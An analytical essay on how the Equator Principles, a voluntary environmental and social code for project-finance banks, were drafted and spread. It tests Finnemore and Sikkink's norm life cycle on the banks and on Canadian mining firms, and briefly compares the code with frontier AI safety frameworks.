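# How Voluntary Standards Spread Among Competing Firms: The Equator Principles and Their Lessons for Frontier AI Safety Commitments

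## What the Equator Principles are and what a norm cascade is

The Equator Principles are a voluntary code for banks and other lenders that finance large projects such as dams, mines, pipelines and power stations. A lender that signs agrees to assess each such project for harm to people and the environment before lending, and to refuse the loan if the project does not meet the code's requirements. Ten banks launched the code in 2003, and more than a hundred institutions have signed it since. The code is an example of private governance, in which firms or other non-state bodies write rules and apply them to themselves without being legally required to.

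The signatories compete for business with one another and with lenders that never signed. The checks take time and money, and a client who dislikes them can look for another bank, so it is not obvious why a bank would sign or keep its promise afterwards. Political scientists who study how states adopt new standards of conduct offer one possible answer. In many of their cases, adoption starts slowly, reaches a threshold and then speeds up because others have adopted, a pattern known as a norm cascade. The same question applies to developers of the most capable AI systems, who now publish safety frameworks that set out the severe risks they test for and what they will do at set thresholds. Like the Equator Principles, which are more than twenty years old, these frameworks began as voluntary promises by competitors.

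### One loan, fourteen banks

Suppose a mining company wants to open a copper mine in the Andes of southern Peru, at a cost of US$2 billion. If it borrowed in its own name, its lenders could look to its whole business for repayment. Under project finance, it instead sets up a new company that may only build, own and run the mine, and the new company takes the loan. The lenders are repaid from sales of the mine's copper. If the mine fails, they have a claim on its assets and little else. They therefore have their own reason to care whether villagers block the access road or a court suspends the water permit, since either could stop the mine from producing the copper that repays the loan.

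The owners put up US$600 million and need to borrow the remaining US$1.4 billion. Few banks want to lend that much to a single site, so a group of them, called a syndicate, shares the loan. Suppose the syndicate has fourteen members, each lending US$100 million. One of them, the lead arranger, organises the syndicate, checks the project and negotiates the terms, and the other thirteen rely on its work. This arrangement can extend the code to loans from banks that have not signed it. If four of the fourteen banks have signed the Equator Principles, they cannot lend unless the project complies, and the simplest way to satisfy them is to write their conditions into the agreement that all fourteen share. A lead arranger that has signed is in the best position to make sure this happens.

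The mine falls well within the code's scope. The fourth version of the Equator Principles (2020), which is still in force, covers project finance for any project that costs US$10 million or more. It also covers project-related corporate loans, where an ordinary company borrows and most of the money goes to one project under its control. These loans must run for at least two years, and both the total loan and the individual bank's commitment (before it sells any of it on) must be at least US$50 million. The code excludes leasing, hedging and loans for general corporate purposes. If the mining company borrowed US$2 billion without earmarking it and later spent it on the mine, the signatories among its lenders would not have to review the mine under the Principles.

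### From category to covenant

Under Principle 1, each signatory assigns the project to one of three categories. Category A covers projects whose possible harms are significant and "diverse, irreversible or unprecedented". Category B covers projects whose possible harms are limited, few in number, mostly confined to the site and largely reversible. Category C covers projects that do little or no harm. Our mine belongs in category A because it would fill a valley with its waste, draw on a river that farmers use and move three hundred Quechua-speaking families off their land. Most projects are milder. Of the 18 project-finance loans that the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo closed under the code in 2025, five were in category A, ten in B and three in C, according to its *Projects assessed according to the Equator Principles*.

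Nearly all the later requirements depend on the project's category. Several apply to every category A project but to category B projects only "as appropriate", and the bank judges what is appropriate. A bank that placed a borderline mine in category B would still have to follow the code, but it would have much more discretion in how it did so.

Principle 2 requires the client to carry out the assessment. For a category A project, the mining company must produce a full environmental and social impact assessment that covers effects on human rights and the physical risks climate change poses to the site. If the mine will emit more than 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, including emissions from the electricity it buys, the company must also analyse lower-emission alternatives and explain why it did not choose them.

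Principle 3 sets the standards against which a project is assessed. In "designated" countries, these are the host country's laws. Everywhere else, they are the Performance Standards, which are the environmental and social rules of the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's private-sector lender, together with the World Bank Group's environmental, health and safety guidelines. A designated country must belong to the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies, and be on the World Bank's list of high-income countries. The Equator Principles office listed 35 designated countries in March 2026. Chile is on the list but Peru is not, so our mine must meet the Performance Standards. The same mine across the border in Chile would on most points need to satisfy only Chilean law, though the bank would consider whether any of the IFC's standards might serve as extra guidance.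 An exception applies to projects that would move Indigenous people off their traditional land, as ours would. In every country, the bank must have an independent consultant evaluate the consultation with them, and its outcome, against both the IFC's standard on Indigenous peoples and national law. The test for designation is a proxy, since the signatories do not themselves examine how well any country enforces its environmental law.

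It also means the banks have tied their code to a text that another institution controls. The IFC is now revising its standards, which the Equator Principles (2025) still described in October 2025 as the code's "foundational benchmark". Its revisions will probably change what private banks ask of a project such as a mine in Peru, although a bank may accept a "justified deviation" from the benchmark.

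If the assessment identifies problems, Principle 4 requires the company to write a management plan. If that plan falls short of the applicable standard, the company and the bank agree on an action plan to close the gaps. For the mine, the action plan might require a second lining under the waste dam by a certain date, or replacement farmland for the families before any of them move.

Principle 5 requires the company to consult the people affected before construction starts and to keep consulting them afterwards, in their own language and without intimidation. Because the mine would relocate Indigenous people from their traditional land, the Performance Standards also call for their free, prior and informed consent. The code defines consent more weakly than the term suggests, since it does not require unanimity and no individual or sub-group can block the project. If the company has negotiated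 in good faith and it is still unclear whether the community agreed, the bank, which stands to earn interest on the loan, decides on a consultant's advice whether to treat the case as a justified deviation. Principle 6 adds a grievance mechanism through which villagers and workers can complain about the mine at no cost and without retaliation, and which must not prevent them from going to court.

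An outside consultant then reviews the whole file under Principle 7. The consultant must have no direct tie to the mining company and be acceptable to the bank. This review is compulsory for category A projects.

Principle 8 turns the documents the company has produced so far into contract terms. In the loan agreement, the company makes covenants, or binding promises to the lenders, to obey the host country's environmental and social law, carry out the management and action plans, report on both at least once a year, and, where relevant, dismantle the site properly at the end. If the waste dam's second lining never appears, the bank first works with the company to fix the problem and allows a grace period. If that fails, the bank "reserves the right" to use its remedies, but does not have to. The most severe is calling a default, which would let the lenders demand their money back. Principle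 9 extends outside scrutiny over the life of the loan, with independent experts monitoring the mine or verifying the company's own figures.

Principle 10 covers public disclosure. The company puts at least a summary of its impact assessment online. The bank publishes yearly totals of its deals by category, sector and region, and submits the names of its project-finance deals for publication if the company consents. An outsider can therefore learn how many category A mines a bank financed last year but might not learn which ones, and the totals don't show what conditions the bank imposed.

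The code binds the two sides of the loan very differently. The mining company has signed a contract, and its lenders can enforce it. The bank has made a public promise. By the code's disclaimer, the Principles create no rights for anyone and no liability to anyone, so a displaced family could not use them to sue a bank that lent to a mine in breach. What checks there are on the bank are lighter. At least once every three years each full signatory must undergo an independent review of its own procedures, based on a sample of its deals, and publish a summary. (This is separate from the review of the project under Principle 7, though the code uses the same name for both.)

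The signatories also may not enforce the code together. They can share environmental information about a deal they are all working on, but each must decide alone whether to lend, and their competition-law policy bars them from collectively boycotting a client, a sector or a project. If one signatory turns down the mine in our example, another may look at the same file, call the shortfall a justified deviation, and lend.

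### How a norm spreads among states

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. A sense of "ought" separates norms from other rules. People who break a norm expect disapproval, so they explain themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the United States, which kept explaining why it needed landmines in Korea and would have had no reason to do so if it had not recognised a norm against them. They define norms separately from changes in behaviour, because one cannot measure a norm's effect if that effect is part of the definition. This distinction matters for banks, which could adopt the language of the Equator Principles while lending much as before.

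Their model, the norm life cycle, has three stages: emergence, cascade and internalisation. They argue that different actors, motives and mechanisms drive each one.

A norm emerges because somebody campaigns for it. Finnemore and Sikkink call such people norm entrepreneurs. One of their examples is Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker who saw the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross, and pressed for the treaty that protects medical staff and the wounded in war. They think it is hard to explain people like Dunant without empathy, altruism or belief in the idea. Norm entrepreneurs work by persuasion, and they meet resistance because new norms compete with existing ones. They sometimes have to violate accepted standards of behaviour, as the suffragettes did when they broke windows and refused to pay taxes. They also need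 an organisation to work from, either a campaign group built for the purpose or a standing body such as the World Bank, whose staff and structure then shape which norms it promotes. Women's suffrage spread without first being written into specific international rules, but most norms must be written into such rules before they can spread widely, because written rules make clear what counts as a violation.

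Once enough states have adopted the norm, other governments begin to adopt it with little or no pressure at home. The mechanism is now socialisation, in which leading states, international organisations and campaign networks praise governments that conform and censure those that do not. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that governments respond because they want legitimacy abroad, partly to support their legitimacy at home, because they want to show that they belong, and because their leaders want others to think well of them. Material rewards and penalties can reinforce this pressure. Finnemore and Sikkink insist that following a norm can itself be self-interested. This is sensible, but it makes the model harder to test, because an actor that joins for advantage may look the same from outside as one that joins to belong.

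In the last stage, few people still argue about the norm, just as few now debate whether women should vote. People conform almost automatically, out of habit and because professional training teaches newcomers what to value. This makes an internalised norm powerful but also hard to observe, since there is little controversy left to study.

### One third, and the states that matter

The tipping point separates a norm's emergence from its cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively propose that tipping rarely happens before a third of all states have adopted the norm, and that some states matter more than others. A state is critical if the norm's aim would be compromised without it. France and Britain were critical to the ban on landmines because both produced them, whereas a country that neither made nor used mines was not. The two countries' decision in mid-1997 to support the ban may have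 helped set off the cascade. A state may also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela.

Women's suffrage is the slower of their two main cases. Only twenty countries, about a third of those then in existence, had given women the vote by 1930, although the Seneca Falls Conference, an early landmark of the American women's movement, took place in 1848. Some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. Until 1930, countries gave women the vote only under strong pressure from their own suffrage organisations, but afterwards some did so without any such pressure. New Zealand, Australia and Finland went first, and two great powers, the United States and Britain, followed ten to twenty years later.

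If twenty states were a third of the total, only about forty remained, so some of the forty-eight later adopters must have been new states. New states could write the vote into their first laws without overturning anything. This does not undo the finding, but part of the acceleration reflects growth in the number of states rather than policy changes in existing ones.

The landmine ban moved much faster. By May 1997 about sixty states, again roughly a third, supported a ban. Finnemore and Sikkink mistakenly write that 124 states ratified the treaty that December. In fact, 122 states signed it at the Ottawa conference that month, according to the United Nations disarmament office's *Joining the Mine Ban Convention*. Ratification, the step by which a state accepts the obligation, usually needs a vote in the national parliament. Only Canada, Ireland and Mauritius had ratified the treaty by the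 end of the conference, according to Arms Control Today's *122 States Sign Ottawa Landmine Treaty*. The treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999, six months after the required fortieth ratification, which therefore came in about September 1998.

The correction matters because the three figures count different acts. The sixty states counted in May 1997 had endorsed only an idea, since negotiators did not adopt the treaty's text until September. In December, 122 states signed that text, and nine months later forty had bound themselves to it. Each figure measures adoption of the norm in some sense, but the fastest growth came from acts that committed states to less. Counting signatures to a voluntary code raises the same problem.

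The ban also shows that a norm can cascade without some of the actors that matter most, since the United States, China and Russia did not sign. Finnemore and Sikkink correctly observe that the norm cascaded anyway and that unanimity among critical states is unnecessary. But they define critical states as those whose absence compromises the norm's aim, so a rising number of adopters is weak evidence that the aim is being met. Adopters can also leave, and the norm life cycle has no stage for withdrawal. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew from the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026.

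Many norms never reach a tipping point, as Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge. The temperance movement, which shared many of its organisers with the campaigns against slavery and for women's votes, failed to reach one. Finnemore and Sikkink also concede that nobody has a theory of why tipping happens or can predict when it will. The one-third figure is a regularity drawn from a small number of past cases.

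Finnemore and Sikkink built their model to explain norms among states, and it is unclear how well it describes firms that compete. They mention firms mainly in passing, as in a footnote about environmental campaigners who lobbied McDonald's directly over its clamshell sandwich boxes. Parts of the model may still apply to banks, which work together repeatedly in syndicates, employ professionals who move between them, and care about their reputations. Other parts seem harder to apply. A bank that refuses to finance a mine may lose the fee to a rival, whereas a government that gave women the vote did not lose customers to a neighbour that refused. The model's tipping point of about a third is also easier to define for states, which form a short and fairly settled list, than for the world's project lenders.

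## How the Equator Principles began and spread, 2003 to 2026

In the early 1990s, after fierce protests over the Narmada dam in India, the World Bank and other public lenders sharply cut their financing of large infrastructure in developing countries, especially dams. Commercial banks took their place, increasingly financing mines, pipelines and power stations as governments privatised utilities and opened up to foreign capital. Wright (2008), in *Environmental Governance in International Banking*, traced the Equator Principles to this change, partly through interviews with the people involved. Campaigners had spent years pressing the World Bank to adopt environmental and social rules, but those rules did not apply to projects it did not finance.

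The Three Gorges dam on the Yangtze made the gap obvious. It would displace more than a million people, and the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank and the US government's overseas investment agency all decided not to support it. In 1995 Friends of the Earth and the International Rivers Network began campaigning against the investment banks Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley, which they accused of supporting the dam indirectly by selling bonds for Chinese state banks. The two investment banks either denied financing the dam or replied that the Chinese banks had promised not to spend the money on it.

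### Campaigns at the branch door

Many commercial banks that financed projects also took deposits and issued credit cards at home, and this consumer business was usually far larger than project finance. At the Royal Bank of Scotland, it was roughly 37 times as large in 2006. A protest outside a high-street branch therefore threatened much more than the income from one loan. Syndication also exposed more banks to protest, since a bank with a small share of another bank's deal could be blamed for the whole project.

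Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, began campaigning against ABN Amro in 1995. The bank was helping to finance a copper and gold mine in the Indonesian province then called Irian Jaya. The American company that ran the mine, Freeport-McMoRan, was dumping thousands of tonnes of mine waste into a river that people downstream relied on. *Banking on sustainability?* (Carbonell, 2005) gives the mine's location correctly, but Wright mistakenly places it in Papua New Guinea, on the other half of the island.

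In 1997 Milieudefensie asked to see ABN Amro's chief executive and was given a meeting with Herman Mulder, a career banker who had just taken a senior post in risk management. The bank had never invited an environmental group to its offices. Mulder promised a reply within three weeks, but it came a month late. In the meantime, Milieudefensie had begun asking the bank's retail customers whether they knew what ABN Amro was doing with their money. At a second meeting Mulder conceded that the bank should have known about the damage and offered to sell its share in the project. Milieudefensie asked him not to. Public insurers had already dropped out of the mine, and the campaigners had concluded that a lender they could influence was better than a replacement with lower standards. ABN Amro later published its first environmental policy and announced guidelines for financing mines.

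The campaign against Citigroup, then the world's largest project-finance bank, was much louder. The San Francisco-based Rainforest Action Network announced its concerns at the bank's shareholder meeting in April 2000 and campaigned for four years. Citigroup was advertising itself as the best consumer bank in the world, so the campaigners targeted its customers. They demonstrated outside branches and ran a full-page newspaper advertisement calling the chief executive, Sandy Weill, an environmental villain. They also bought television spots in which film stars cut up their Citibank cards, and some 20,000 customers reportedly did the same.

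### Drafting in nine months

A bank that responded to this pressure by tightening its own rules could lose business to one that did not. Mulder told Wright that ABN Amro had bid to arrange the loan for an oil project in Venezuela on condition that the project met World Bank standards. An American bank offered the money without the condition and won the deal. Mulder happened to have breakfast planned for the next day with Peter Woicke, head of the IFC, whose rules ABN Amro had already been studying. Woicke suggested bringing the main project-finance banks together. The story flatters ABN Amro, but a Barclays official gave Carbonell a similar account of Barclays, where project-finance staff complained that stricter rules put them at a disadvantage.

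Mulder and Woicke drew their invitation list from the top dozen project-finance banks by lending volume. Nine came to London in October 2002. ABN Amro, Barclays, the German bank WestLB and the IFC each described a project that had gone wrong. Such candour was unusual among competitors, who normally met only to negotiate particular loans. Citigroup then proposed a common framework. By the end of the day the banks had set up a working group of ABN Amro, Barclays, Citigroup and WestLB, with an IFC adviser, Glen Armstrong, to help. All four banks had faced public controversy. Campaigners had linked Barclays to the destruction of Indonesian forests, and WestLB was in trouble over an oil pipeline in Ecuador.

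The four banks first considered writing their own standards and covering only oil and gas or mining. They dropped both ideas. Drafting from scratch would have taken too long and given the banks too much to disagree about, whereas the IFC's rules already existed, suited private-sector projects and carried some weight with campaigners and clients. IJGlobal's *A matter of principal*, a trade-press article from early 2004, adds that the banks wanted a neutral standard that none of them could claim as its own. Armstrong and another IFC official, Suellen Lazarus, maintained that the IFC had not pushed its rules on the banks, although Woicke later told campaigners that the Principles were the IFC's biggest achievement.

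In February 2003 Citigroup hosted a second London workshop on a draft then called the Greenwich Principles, after the nearby district. The discussion was heated. Several banks worried about legal consequences, and banks that campaigners had left alone saw little reason to change credit procedures that seemed to work. American banks feared that a binding agreement among competitors might break US antitrust law. Armstrong told Carbonell that this was one reason the code ended up loose and voluntary. The banks also showed the draft to campaign groups, who pointed out that it had no reporting requirement, no way of checking compliance and no secretariat. The drafters added none of the three. They adopted the IFC's environmental standards but not its disclosure policy, because they did not want to reveal their clients' affairs or their own methods.

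The last meeting took place in Düsseldorf in May. Some banks wanted precise rules that everyone would apply alike, and others wanted room for judgement. They also argued over whether to exempt projects that cost less than US$50 million, and they included the exemption, which some banks had made a condition of joining. The banks renamed the draft to show that it applied worldwide and, according to several of Wright's interviewees, because "Greenwich" was too easy to turn into "Greenwash".

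Ten banks adopted the Equator Principles on 4 June 2003, at the IFC's annual meeting for bankers in Washington. A month earlier, the organisers had hoped for ten but had not counted on reaching that number. In a Financial Times report from the day of the adoption, *Banks sign up for responsible lending accord*, Sevastopulo (2003) names the same four drafters.

### Counting the signatories

Ten banks were founding adopters, and the IFC (2003) named them all in its press release that day: ABN Amro, Barclays, Citigroup, Crédit Lyonnais, Credit Suisse, HVB, Rabobank, Royal Bank of Scotland, WestLB and Westpac. They came from seven countries, and only Citigroup and the Australian bank Westpac were based outside Europe. By December, according to IJGlobal, 18 signatories were meeting in Amsterdam to discuss how to apply the code. A dataset that shows only eight first adopters, or 14 by the end of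 2003, is therefore missing some. Mergers are one possible reason, since a list compiled later may leave out a bank that has changed its name or owner. *The Equator Principles: Do They Make Banks More Sustainable?* (Weber and Acheta, 2016) includes a table of the founders, with notes that Crédit Lyonnais had become Calyon and that HVB belonged to UniCredit.

Later totals come mostly from the signatories' own organisation, in its *Activity Report 2022* and on its current membership page, *Signatories & EPFI Reporting*.

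| Date | Signatories | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2003 | 10 | IFC |
| December 2003 | at least 18 | IJGlobal |
| July 2005 | 33 | Carbonell |
| 2008 | more than 60 | Wright |
| December 2015 | 83 | Weber and Acheta |
| End of 2021 | 126 | Equator Principles |
| End of 2022 | 138 | Equator Principles |
| August 2026 | 126 | Equator Principles |

The total in August 2026 was back where it had been at the end of 2021, mainly because US banks left in 2024. Sweden's export credit agency joined on 24 September 2026, according to the news page of the Equator Principles (2026), which would bring the total to 127 if no member has left since August. Other recent members include Germany's Commerzbank and Turkey's Garanti BBVA, which both joined in 2025. IAIA's *The Main Thing Is to Keep the Main Thing*, published by the professional association for impact assessors, describes the loss of North American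 banks as balanced by new members from Asia and elsewhere. That description is too favourable, because the August total was twelve below the 2022 total. The association's members also have an interest in the code, since they earn their living from the kind of study it requires.

The membership has also become more varied. In early 2004 the 20 signatories all came from Europe, North America, Japan and Australia. By the end of 2022 signatories came from 38 countries, and growth since 2017 had been strongest in Asia and Oceania. Membership in Asia more than doubled between 2019 and 2022. All 14 institutions that joined in 2022 came from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan or Thailand, and most were Taiwanese. Besides commercial banks, the signatories include several export credit agencies, which are state bodies that support a country's exporters with loans and guarantees, and at least one life insurer.

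### How much lending the code covers

The signatories' share of the market matters more than their number, because a count gives Citigroup and a small Taiwanese bank equal weight. The ten founders underwrote about 30% of the world's syndicated project loans in 2002, according to the IFC's press release, which used figures from the data company Dealogic. IJGlobal's *Drawing the line*, a trade report from June 2003, put their share at more than a third, based on its own rankings. IJGlobal's 2004 article estimated that 20 signatories had arranged about 80% of project lending in 2003.

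That jump is hard to accept. The ten newcomers would have had to arrange half of all project lending, well above the founders' share, even though the founders included the market leader. The two figures probably measure different things. A loan often has several arrangers, and if an estimate counts the whole loan when any one of them is a signatory, coverage rises quickly as banks join. The article that gives the 80% figure also names no source for it and presents the code largely from the point of view of the IFC, which had an interest in showing that its standards dominated the market.

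Later estimates of the signatories' market share changed little. Carbonell estimated that the 33 signatories of July 2005 held more than 80% of the market, and Wright estimated that the 60 or so of 2008 held more than 85%. If these figures are even roughly right, the large lenders joined early, and the dozens of institutions that followed added little to the code's reach.

Weber and Acheta, who are critics of the code, offer a more modest measure that is easier to check. They found that 20 of the 25 largest arrangers of project finance in 2012 were signatories, though this is a share of banks, not of money. The other five were all Asian: three Indian banks (State Bank of India, ICICI and Axis), Korea Development Bank and Singapore's Oversea-Chinese Banking Corporation. State Bank of India ranked second among the 25. Korea Development Bank has since joined, and in 2022 it represented Asia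 and Oceania on the code's steering committee. All these estimates predate the American departures, so the share today may well be lower.

The organisation itself prefers to count transactions. Its members reported 1,336 project-finance and project-related corporate loans in 2022, 7% more than the year before, and the Equator Principles office reported a further rise of 25% between 2023 and 2024. These figures count each member's participation separately. If all fourteen banks that shared the loan for the Peruvian copper mine were signatories, the mine would be counted fourteen times. Some of the growth may therefore come from more signatories lending in the same syndicates.

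### Three revisions

The code has become broader and more demanding since 2003. The IFC prompted the first revision, in 2006, by replacing its Safeguard Policies with the Performance Standards that March. The signatories adopted the new standards and lowered the threshold for project finance from US$50 million to US$10 million. They also extended the code to cover advisory work, required clients to set up grievance mechanisms and accepted stronger reporting duties for themselves, which campaigners had asked for in 2003.

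In 2013 the signatories extended the code to project-related corporate loans and to bridge loans, which fund a project until longer-term finance is in place. If a loan was large enough and mostly for one project, such as a mine, a company could no longer avoid a review by borrowing in its own name. The 2013 text also introduced requirements to report greenhouse gas emissions and analyse lower-emission alternatives, and it strengthened the requirements on consultation and Indigenous peoples.

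The third revision grew out of a public failure, after signatories had helped to finance the Dakota Access oil pipeline in the United States. *Tracking the Equator Principles* (2026), by the campaign network BankTrack, reports that in 2017 BankTrack and a coalition of Indigenous and civil-society groups demanded that the code rule out new fossil fuel projects. The version that took effect in October 2020 did not rule them out, but it added assessments of climate risk and human rights, tightened the requirements for projects in rich countries, and covered some refinancing and acquisitions. BankTrack, which has an obvious interest in the matter, takes credit for getting the revision started and says the result fell short of its aims.

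Membership grew after all three of these steps, although each could have put new members off. This was partly because the signatories did not have to agree on every new requirement from scratch. When the IFC changed its standards in 2006, keeping the old ones would have left the banks with different standards from the IFC, which lent alongside them in many syndicates. BankTrack feared that the new IFC standards would be weaker, and it persuaded a few banks to promise not to follow them if they were. Most signatories replied that common standards mattered more to them. They also hoped that settling the text would encourage banks that had been waiting to see it to join.

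The revisions also required less of banks than they might seem to. Existing members voted on each revision, and the changes were mostly additions to what had to be assessed, documented and disclosed. The client pays for much of this work, an arrangement the founding banks sought because they lacked the IFC's staff and expertise. Weber and Acheta point out that the 2013 text required high-emitting projects to report their emissions but not to reduce them. The code also did not specify what level of harm should lead a bank to refuse a loan. A bank that joined therefore took on a longer procedure but kept most of its freedom to decide which projects to finance.

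The stricter requirements of 2013 and 2020 may still have deterred some banks from joining. Membership totals do not include banks that stayed out because of those requirements, and membership might have grown faster under a looser code.

### A small office and a pending review

In its first years the code had hardly any organisation behind it. One of the signatory banks ran the website, which could list any institution that said it followed the Principles. The signatories formed an association in 2010, which partly met the campaigners' old complaint that the code had no secretariat. Since January 2024 a company, Equator Principles Limited, has legally represented the code and signed its contracts, according to Equator Principles' *Our Strategy*. A steering committee elected by the signatories still governs it.

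The staff is very small for a code that covers lending on every continent. It consists of a chief executive (a post created in 2023), a technical adviser and a secretariat of four part-timers, equivalent to 2.5 full-time posts. Each of the 126 members pays an annual fee of £7,500 in 2026, or about £945,000 in total, which is less than one-thousandth of the cost of the US$2 billion copper mine. For a large bank, the fee is tiny compared with the cost of applying the code.

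Joining now requires more than a declaration. A newcomer starts as a probationary signatory and may leave transaction numbers and project names out of its first public report. To become a full signatory, it must complete that first round of reporting and undergo an independent review of its procedures. A third category, for institutions not currently active in the kinds of finance the Principles cover, has no members. The office checks that reports arrive and contain the required items, but it does not verify what banks report or how they apply the Principles.

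The independent reviews, which full signatories must repeat periodically, partly meet the campaigners' 2003 demand for a way to check compliance. When the signatories released the current text in late 2019, they also promised to consider a central grievance mechanism where people harmed by a project could complain about how banks had applied the code. According to BankTrack, the chair has since said that this will not happen.

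A fourth revision may be coming, though slowly. In November 2023 the organisation announced a review of the Principles to begin in 2024. A working group led by four institutions, including BNP Paribas and Standard Chartered, is now choosing topics for a possible update. As of July 2026 BankTrack could find no published timetable. The IFC is also revising its Performance Standards. In 2006 the signatories rewrote their code within four months of the IFC finishing its new standards. There were only about 40 signatories then, and a new text must now win a vote among three times as many.

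## The case that firms are socialised into norms as states are

One explanation for the spread of the Equator Principles is that banks learned from one another what a respectable project lender does. On this view, banks responded to praise, criticism and the wish to belong, as governments did when they followed others in giving women the vote, and in time bank staff stopped thinking of the Principles' checks as optional. This is compatible with banks wanting profits, because managers would still learn partly from people outside their own bank which risks are their responsibility and what counts as a good loan.

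### The life cycle applied to banks

The life cycle begins with norm entrepreneurs, and the campaign groups fit that role well. In the mid-1990s a bank could say that a mine's effect on a river was a matter for the mine's owners and the local government. Milieudefensie and the Rainforest Action Network rejected that answer, and they stood to gain no business by doing so. In January 2003 a coalition of groups issued the Collevecchio Declaration, which asked banks to commit to sustainability, responsibility, accountability and transparency in all their operations. Project finance made up less than 5% of commercial banks' activity. O'Sullivan and O'Dwyer's *The structuration of issue-based fields* quotes a campaigner who explained that the groups wanted to agree on their own idea of "just finance" before negotiating, so that they would not end up asking only for what the banks thought possible.

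The IFC supplied the organisational platform that a new norm needs, and the norm became narrower in the process. The IFC's rules were a procedure for reviewing one project at a time, and the banks had their own reasons for going no further. A Dutch banker called project finance the only product in which banks were both exposed to the risk and able to do something about it.

The founding banks then had a role like that of leading states. Citigroup's participation mattered to the code as France's and Britain's did to the landmine ban. A banker at one of the six institutions that joined the four drafters for the launch recalled thinking that if "the big boys are in there", the code had to be serious. Banks that signed in the following months told O'Sullivan and O'Dwyer much the same.

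Finnemore and Sikkink attribute the cascade to governments' desire for legitimacy, conformity and esteem, and banks could plausibly have the same motives. Signing lets a lender tell critics that it follows accepted practice. If its usual syndicate partners have all signed, a lender that has not stands out and has to keep explaining why. Esteem motivates individuals, and the people who run project-finance departments negotiate with the same few dozen counterparts for years. Most of them presumably want those counterparts to think well of them.

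In the last stage, habit and professional training take over. A bank that signs has to find or train people to run the reviews, and those people then have a career interest in the reviews being done well. Lawyers and consultants learn the code too. A British banker said in about 2007 that the code's biggest success, more than its 54 signatories, was that lawyers, environmental consultants and bankers all used the word "Equator" and knew which standards it referred to. A young lawyer drafting the loan agreement for our Peruvian copper mine might include the environmental covenants because agreements of that kind contain them, even if she has no opinion about mines.

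### Five years of argument between campaigners and bankers

O'Sullivan and O'Dwyer followed the code from 2003 to 2008. They did 28 interviews: ten with campaigners from nine organisations, fourteen at ten signatory banks, and four with a lawyer, a consultant and two mining companies. Four of the banks had helped launch the code, three had joined by October 2003, and three between late 2005 and late 2007. They also read public and private documents, and O'Sullivan drew on her earlier work at the United Nations Environment Programme's finance initiative, where she had watched banks and campaigners deal with each other.

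They conclude that the two sides built an "issue-based field", a set of organisations with different purposes that keep dealing with one another because they all have a stake in one issue. Here the issue was what a project lender owes to people affected by its loans. A bank could not easily stay out of the field by ignoring the issue, since others would keep deciding what was expected of it.

Much of the contact was hostile. The campaign groups formed a permanent network, BankTrack, in January 2004 and asked the signatories for a way to hold each bank to account. The signatories refused. They told O'Sullivan and O'Dwyer that no bank had the right to tell another how to run its business, and that the founders had a "gentleman's agreement" to take disclosure seriously. But they began meeting the campaigners every year and set up a joint working group on disclosure. When the banks revised the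 code in 2006, they added a duty to report publicly once a year, with a footnote specifying the minimum content. BankTrack's coordinator called the result inadequate but said the footnote would not have existed without the campaigners' recommendations.

Pressure for the next concession, mandatory reporting, came partly from the member banks themselves. O'Sullivan and O'Dwyer count about forty signatories by 2007, of which only ten to fifteen were active. Some of the others had no project-finance business, and some went on financing highly questionable projects. BankTrack checked the reports of banks that had joined before 2007 and found that 40% fell short of the minimum, 19% met it and 40% exceeded it. The active banks, annoyed with members who used the code for publicity, decided to make reporting a condition of membership. Several of the founders, who had left any reporting duty out of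 the code four years earlier, wanted to impose one on their peers.

This is probably the best evidence in the study for socialisation, although it has an obvious rival explanation, that idle members damage a reputation active members have worked to build. The late joiners' accounts are similarly mixed. At a French bank, senior managers had heard from the IFC and other banks that they ought to join, which sounds like peer pressure. But the bank's dealmakers had also asked it to join, because they needed the code to share loans with other lenders. An interviewee at a Dutch-Belgian bank valued being able to phone colleagues at rival banks for advice, which makes it easier to learn a norm and also makes membership less burdensome.

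In O'Sullivan and O'Dwyer's account, the campaigners changed the banks' conduct somewhat, but the banks also redefined the norm. The banks recast concern for affected communities as a type of credit risk, which their existing committees could handle without much disruption. They could do this because the issue was new and vague, and they had the staff and money to define it. O'Sullivan and O'Dwyer call this partial capture, but they also found that the banks' concessions grew as the argument went on, and they warn against dismissing small ones.

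The interviews are limited as evidence of motive. Most of the bankers held senior posts in environmental and social risk, so the code had made their work more important. Every bank in the sample reported more than the minimum, so the members who did least are missing. The interviewees also reviewed and approved their transcripts, and some edited them heavily. The study is therefore much better evidence of the order in which the banks made concessions than of why the less active members had signed.

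### How "sustainable development" spread in mining

Mining companies provide a second test, this time among borrowers rather than lenders. Dashwood's *Theoretical explanation of CSR adoption* applies the norm life cycle to the adoption of corporate social responsibility (CSR) by the Canadian companies Noranda, Placer Dome and Barrick. The norm, which was looser than the Equator Principles, was that mining companies should answer for their social and environmental effects and describe this duty as "sustainable development".

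In the 1990s governments in rich countries tightened their environmental rules, and campaigners used new communications technology to publicise damage at remote mines. By the middle of the decade the mining industry's reputation was bad enough to affect its access to finance, land and markets, though many executives still disputed the science. Noranda and Placer Dome had begun to change their practices by the early 1990s, and their managers then worked through industry associations to persuade other companies to do the same. After a long consultation with its critics, the industry created the International Council on Mining and Metals in 2001, with more ambitious aims than the association it replaced.

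To find the cascade, Dashwood counted how many major mining companies first used "sustainable development" or "sustainability" in a report title each year. The terms appeared in a few titles around the turn of the century and spread quickly in the mid-2000s. Dashwood takes this rapid spread as the second stage of the life cycle, when a critical mass of companies had accepted the norm.

The count shows that a phrase spread, but it is weaker evidence that the norm did, because changing the title of a report is even easier than signing a code. Dashwood concedes that some companies adopted the phrase to manage their image, that the count cannot show whether companies internalised the norm, and that few if any mining companies behaved consistently with it. Dashwood also gives no figure for the critical mass needed for a tipping point, and infers that the industry reached it from the rapid growth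 that followed, so the tipping point cannot also explain that growth.

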